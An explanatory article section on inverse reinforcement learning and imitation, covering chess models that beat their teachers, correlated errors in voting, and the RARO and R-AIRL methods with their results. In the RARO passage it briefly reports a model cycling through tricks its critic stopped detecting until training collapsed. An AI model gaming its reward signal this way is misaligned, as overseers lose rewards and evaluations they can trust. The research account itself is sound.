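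A reward inferred from people can score answers that nobody has written, but it may contain people's errors. An automatic check doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. For example, a proof checker will accept a valid proof even if every mathematician expected the theorem to be false. But automatic checks are narrow. A program can pass a test suite and still fail on a case the tests left out, and a proof checker doesn't assess whether a theorem was worth proving.

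### Automatic checks and new mathematics

The clearest superhuman results come from tasks where a computer can check the outcome. The chess programs described earlier learned from a reward based only on wins, draws and losses. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) attributes much of the recent progress in language models' reasoning to reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks of this kind. According to the paper, this training has brought open models to expert level, which is still short of superhuman.

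Language models have also found new mathematics, but it is harder to say which training signal made this possible. In August 2026, Anthropic described how an unreleased version of its model Claude found a new lower bound concerning the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, whose locations are the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. A staff member who was not a mathematician had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis, and Claude tried 650 ideas without success. After a second request, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of short programs and ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros.

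These details don't show how Claude learned to search. It used numerical checks to test ideas while it worked, but similar checks may not have supplied its reward in training. We therefore can't tell whether IRL contributed to the result.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

A chess experiment gives much clearer evidence about imitation, because the researchers controlled everything the models learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on games from Lichess, an online chess server. The models received the moves and results as text, without the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and a third from those up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move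 in five attempts.

The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1450 to 1500. Under the standard rating formula, a player with a 450-point advantage takes about 93% of the points, so the model limited to 1000 was far stronger than anyone it had learned from. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

These gains appeared only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable output. A common way to apply it is to raise each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescale the results to sum to 1. If three moves have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 66%, 24% and 11%. At 0.001, the temperature that worked best, the model nearly always plays the most probable move.

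#### Why averaging works

Zhang and colleagues proved that in their setting a perfect imitator can't beat its best teacher at the normal temperature of 1. They assume that each of k players is equally likely to have supplied any given move. The model's probabilities are then the average of the players' probabilities, so its expected reward is the average of their rewards:

R(model) = (1/k) Σ R(player i) ≤ max R(player i).

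Lowering the temperature turns this average into a majority vote. Suppose that in some position every player plays the best move 40% of the time and otherwise plays one of six weaker moves, each 10% of the time. A faithful imitator also plays the best move 40% of the time. At a very low temperature, the imitator always plays it, because it is more common than any single weaker move.

Now suppose the players still find the best move 40% of the time, but all make the same mistake the other 60%. That mistake is then the most common move, so the low-temperature model plays it every time and does worse than every player it learned from.

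Players with different strengths can also complement each other. Suppose one player is perfect in openings and picks at random among ten moves in endgames, while another does the reverse. If half the positions are openings, each player finds the best move 55% of the time. Averaging the two players' probabilities gives the best move 55% and every other move 5% in every position, so choosing the move with the highest average is always right.

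This is the same correction that IRL makes with the noisily rational model. In the earlier two-action example, a low-temperature imitator would always choose A after watching the noisy person and always choose B after watching the biased one. The IRL agent makes the same choices, but the imitator makes them without inferring a reward. An inferred reward therefore adds little when the aim is to remove random errors in familiar situations, but it becomes useful when the agent has to act where demonstrations are sparse or circumstances have changed.

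#### How large the effect is

Low temperature helped most in a few positions. For the model limited to 1000, it raised Stockfish's average estimate of the chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%, but in some positions the gain was more than five percentage points. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder.

Zhang and colleagues think the model limited to 1500 failed because the players in its training data were too similar. They measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions, and found less variety in the datasets with higher rating limits. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes.

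The models were better than their demonstrators but far from superhuman. Zhang and colleagues warn that the experiment shows only the removal of errors and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

### Shared errors and specialist knowledge

Voting becomes less useful as errors become more alike. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for the effective number of independent votes when N attempts have an average error correlation of ρ:

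effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth only 2.6 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Giving each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards, did not solve the problem in the paper's tests on competition mathematics.

Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the correct option, but the vote couldn't identify which one.

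Better models may not solve this problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the errors of more capable models are more closely correlated. It also cites an experiment in which taking the median of 30 attempts by the same model improved the results of weak models a lot but did not improve those of the strongest.

#### Learning whom to believe

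A model can avoid shared errors if people write mostly about what they know. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this with simulated writers and a large collection of facts about fictional people and places. They first reproduced the averaging result with a hundred writers, who each knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on their text answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature, but did only about as well as a single writer at normal temperature.

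They then gave each writer special areas of knowledge. For two writers, a and b, they proved that a faithful imitator can beat both only if

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0,

where rₐ is how well writer a does on a question, gₐ is the share of the text on that question that comes from writer a, and E is the average over all questions. In other words, the better-informed writer must tend to be the one who writes more.

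For example, suppose a doctor and a lawyer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's. Each is right 60% of the time overall. If each writes 90% of the text on their own field, an imitator will be right

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%

of the time in both fields, even without a low temperature. If both write equally about everything, it will be right only 60% of the time. The chess proof rules out an advantage of this kind because it assumes that every player contributes equally to every position.

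A vote is also more accurate when people specialise. Suppose 90 people share a false belief about a disease and ten doctors know better. If everyone writes about the disease once, the false belief wins by 90 to 10, but if the doctors each write ten times, the truth wins by 100 to 90. In Abreu and colleagues' experiments, models became almost perfectly accurate even when each writer knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough writers and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

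The hardest test used questions that no single writer could answer. For example, one writer might know where a poet was born, and another might know which river runs through that town. A larger model answered 34% of these questions correctly, and more than 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. Simple guessing shortcuts scored 20%. The model was combining facts that its writers had supplied, and Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

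### Rewards inferred from expert reasoning

Researchers have also applied IRL directly to expert answers. Expert data often contain answers without the reasoning behind them, so supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to produce an answer without working it out. With a reward inferred from the expert answers, the model can try different lines of reasoning and keep those that lead to better results.

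#### Telling the expert from the model

Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, is a descendant of GAIL, the adversarial method described earlier. It works as follows:

1. The model reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. A critic compares this answer with the expert's and decides which one the expert wrote, or declares a tie.
3. The critic earns a reward for identifying the expert, and the model earns one for being mistaken for the expert. Both earn a smaller reward for a tie.
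4. Reinforcement learning improves both, and the process repeats.

The same language model writes the answers and acts as the critic. Half of the critic's training uses answers from earlier rounds. Without this, the model cycled through a few tricks that the critic no longer detected, and training collapsed.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on two tasks with known answers, Countdown and DeepMath. In Countdown, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the demonstrations. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

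| Training | Countdown, 1.5-billion-parameter model | DeepMath, 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 2.0% | 44.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with an automatic check | 57.7% | 66.2% |

RARO clearly beat supervised fine-tuning, though on DeepMath this was a low bar because fine-tuning made the model slightly worse. On Countdown, RARO did not beat its demonstrator, GPT-5, which scored 100% because the researchers had discarded every problem it couldn't solve.

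The gains came from reasoning for longer. On Countdown, the fine-tuned model scored 40.7% however much text it could write, while RARO's score rose from 33.1% with a limit of 256 tokens (short pieces of text) to 61.3% with 4,096. RARO's reasoning included trying a combination, finding the total too high and starting again, none of which appeared in the fine-tuned model's answers.

The critic was also useful after training for choosing among the model's answers. When it picked the winners in a knockout tournament of 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 68.4%. Since the critic can identify some good answers that the model produces only occasionally, the learned reward contains information that the model has not learned.

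#### Scoring the steps

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used demonstrations that included the reasoning. In their method, R-AIRL, a classifier learns to separate good reasoning from bad. The good examples are the experts' reasoning and any reasoning by the model that reaches the same final answer. The bad examples are reasoning that reaches a different answer and expert reasoning with deliberately inserted errors. Mixing the sources in this way makes it harder for the classifier to rely on writing style. If D is the probability it gives to a piece of reasoning being good, the reward is

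ln D − ln(1 − D).

The table shows the percentage of correct answers with supervised fine-tuning and then with the best of three versions of R-AIRL.

| Test and source of demonstrations | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic, people | 70.1 → 85.8 | 66.6 → 80.6 | 76.6 → 90.4 |
| Mixed academic subjects, language models | 48.1 → 50.6 | 47.2 → 43.3 | 53.9 → 55.6 |
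| Medicine, language models with checks by doctors | 65.4 → 67.1 | 79.5 → 77.6 | 67.4 → 69.2 |

R-AIRL did better in seven of the nine cases. The gains in arithmetic are large, but the other differences are mostly within the margins of error, and picking the best version afterwards makes the method look better than it is. The version mattered a great deal. Scoring only the end of each solution gave Qwen2.5-7B 85.8% in arithmetic, whereas scoring every token gave 38.4%. Training with an automatic check of the final answer gave 89.0%.

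Fanconi and colleagues did not compare the models with the people who wrote the solutions. Their method is also close to an automatic check, because it counts the model's reasoning as good when the final answer matches the expert's. If the expert's answer is wrong, the model is rewarded for reaching the same wrong answer. The model can find better reasoning than the expert's, but it is unlikely to correct the expert's answers.

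Neither method has been shown to produce a model that beats its demonstrators. Kim and colleagues came closest in their tool-use experiment. The learned reward was usually higher for correct answers that none of the flawed demonstrators could have written, but the researchers did not train a model to produce such answers.

### Learning from correct demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict which answer an expert will give, although any correct answer would do. A proof can have millions of valid wordings, and a student can get full marks without knowing which one the teacher would choose. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference between predicting the expert's answer and giving a correct one to show when learning about rewards is easier than imitation.

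The usual theory of imitation assumes that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a fairly small set. Joshi and colleagues assume instead that the *reward* belongs to a small set of rules for which answers are correct. The demonstrator may choose among the correct answers in any way. When demonstrators are always right, this assumption is weaker, because even one rule that accepts two answers allows infinitely many ways of choosing between them. It also makes precise the old argument that a reward describes a task more briefly than a policy does.

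#### How imitation can fail

Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under one rule only 0 is correct, and under another both are. The first rule is the true one, so the demonstrator always answers 0. But the demonstrations also fit the second rule, so an imitator that allows for every way of choosing among correct answers has no reason to avoid 1 on a new question. It could be wrong on almost every question it hasn't seen, even though always answering 0 would be right under both rules.

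Assuming that the demonstrator is equally likely to give any correct answer doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the true rule accepts eleven answers and a false rule accepts ten, they share only one answer, and the demonstrator always gives it. Under this assumption, that answer has probability 1/10 if the false rule holds and 1/11 if the true rule holds, so an imitator that maximises likelihood adopts the false rule. It then chooses with equal probability among ten answers, only one of which is correct.

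#### The voting method

Joshi and colleagues' learner takes a vote among the candidate rules:

1. Give every rule a weight of 1.
2. For each new question, give the answer with the most support, counting the weights of all the rules that accept it.
3. Look at the demonstrator's answer, and discard every rule that rejects it.
4. Double the weight of each remaining rule that rejected the learner's own answer.

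The last step is surprising because the learner never finds out whether its own answer was right. It works because the total weight can't grow. The learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrator's, so the weight added by doubling is no more than the weight removed by discarding. Meanwhile, the true rule is never discarded, and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, which can't exceed the total, so

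M ≤ log₂|R|,

where |R| is the number of candidate rules. With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many questions it faces.

For new questions, the final learner uses the weights from a randomly chosen stage of this process. With a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, its expected error rate is at most 19/1,000, or 1.9%, if the new questions resemble the old ones.

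This method resembles Syed and Schapire's algorithm, which also shifts weight towards the rewards under which the learner does badly. Joshi and colleagues show that the older algorithm can be adapted to this problem, with an error that shrinks like √(log|R|/m) for m demonstrations. When the demonstrator is always right, the error of their own method shrinks faster, like log|R|/m. If log|R|/m is 0.01, its square root is 0.1.

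A version with gentler changes to the weights allows for demonstrators who make mistakes, but it guarantees only that the learner does nearly as well as the demonstrator, not that it does better. No practical version exists yet for language models. A direct implementation has to keep a weight for every candidate reward, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the reward model.

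### Writing, medicine and other tasks without a check

Inferred rewards are most useful where no automatic check exists. Cai and colleagues give analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis as examples, and they tested RARO on poetry. They took about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation and, for each one, had GPT-5 write a short request that the poem might answer. The human poem served as the expert's answer. For 256 new requests, GPT-5 judged whether the model's poem or the human poem was better.

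| Model size | Wins against human poems, supervised fine-tuning | Wins against human poems, RARO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 2.3% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 2.3% | 17.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | 5.9% | 25.0% |

RARO's best model won about four times as often as the fine-tuned one but still lost three comparisons in four. These are small models, and the results improved with size, so a larger one might do better. However, running a tournament among the model's own poems left the win rate at 25.0%, although the same method had worked well in mathematics. The critic could help train a model to write better poems, but using it to choose among them didn't find the ones GPT-5 would prefer. The test used no human readers, so its results reflect only GPT-5's preferences.

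Readers disagree about what makes a good poem, a problem that doesn't arise in mathematics. RARO's scores rose and fell during training on poetry, and Cai and colleagues suggest this may be partly because several styles are equally good. If 60% of readers want rhyme and 40% dislike it, a model trained to imitate what readers ask for will always rhyme when sampled at low temperature, even though the minority isn't making a mistake. Joshi and colleagues' method can handle questions with many correct answers, but it assumes one true rule for which answers are correct. If readers follow different rules, someone has to decide whose rule applies to each request.

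People may also agree on a wrong answer. The medical questions in Fanconi and colleagues' tests had known answers, but many decisions in medicine don't. If doctors shared a false belief about a drug's long-term effects, their demonstrations would reflect it, and a vote or an inferred reward would probably preserve it.
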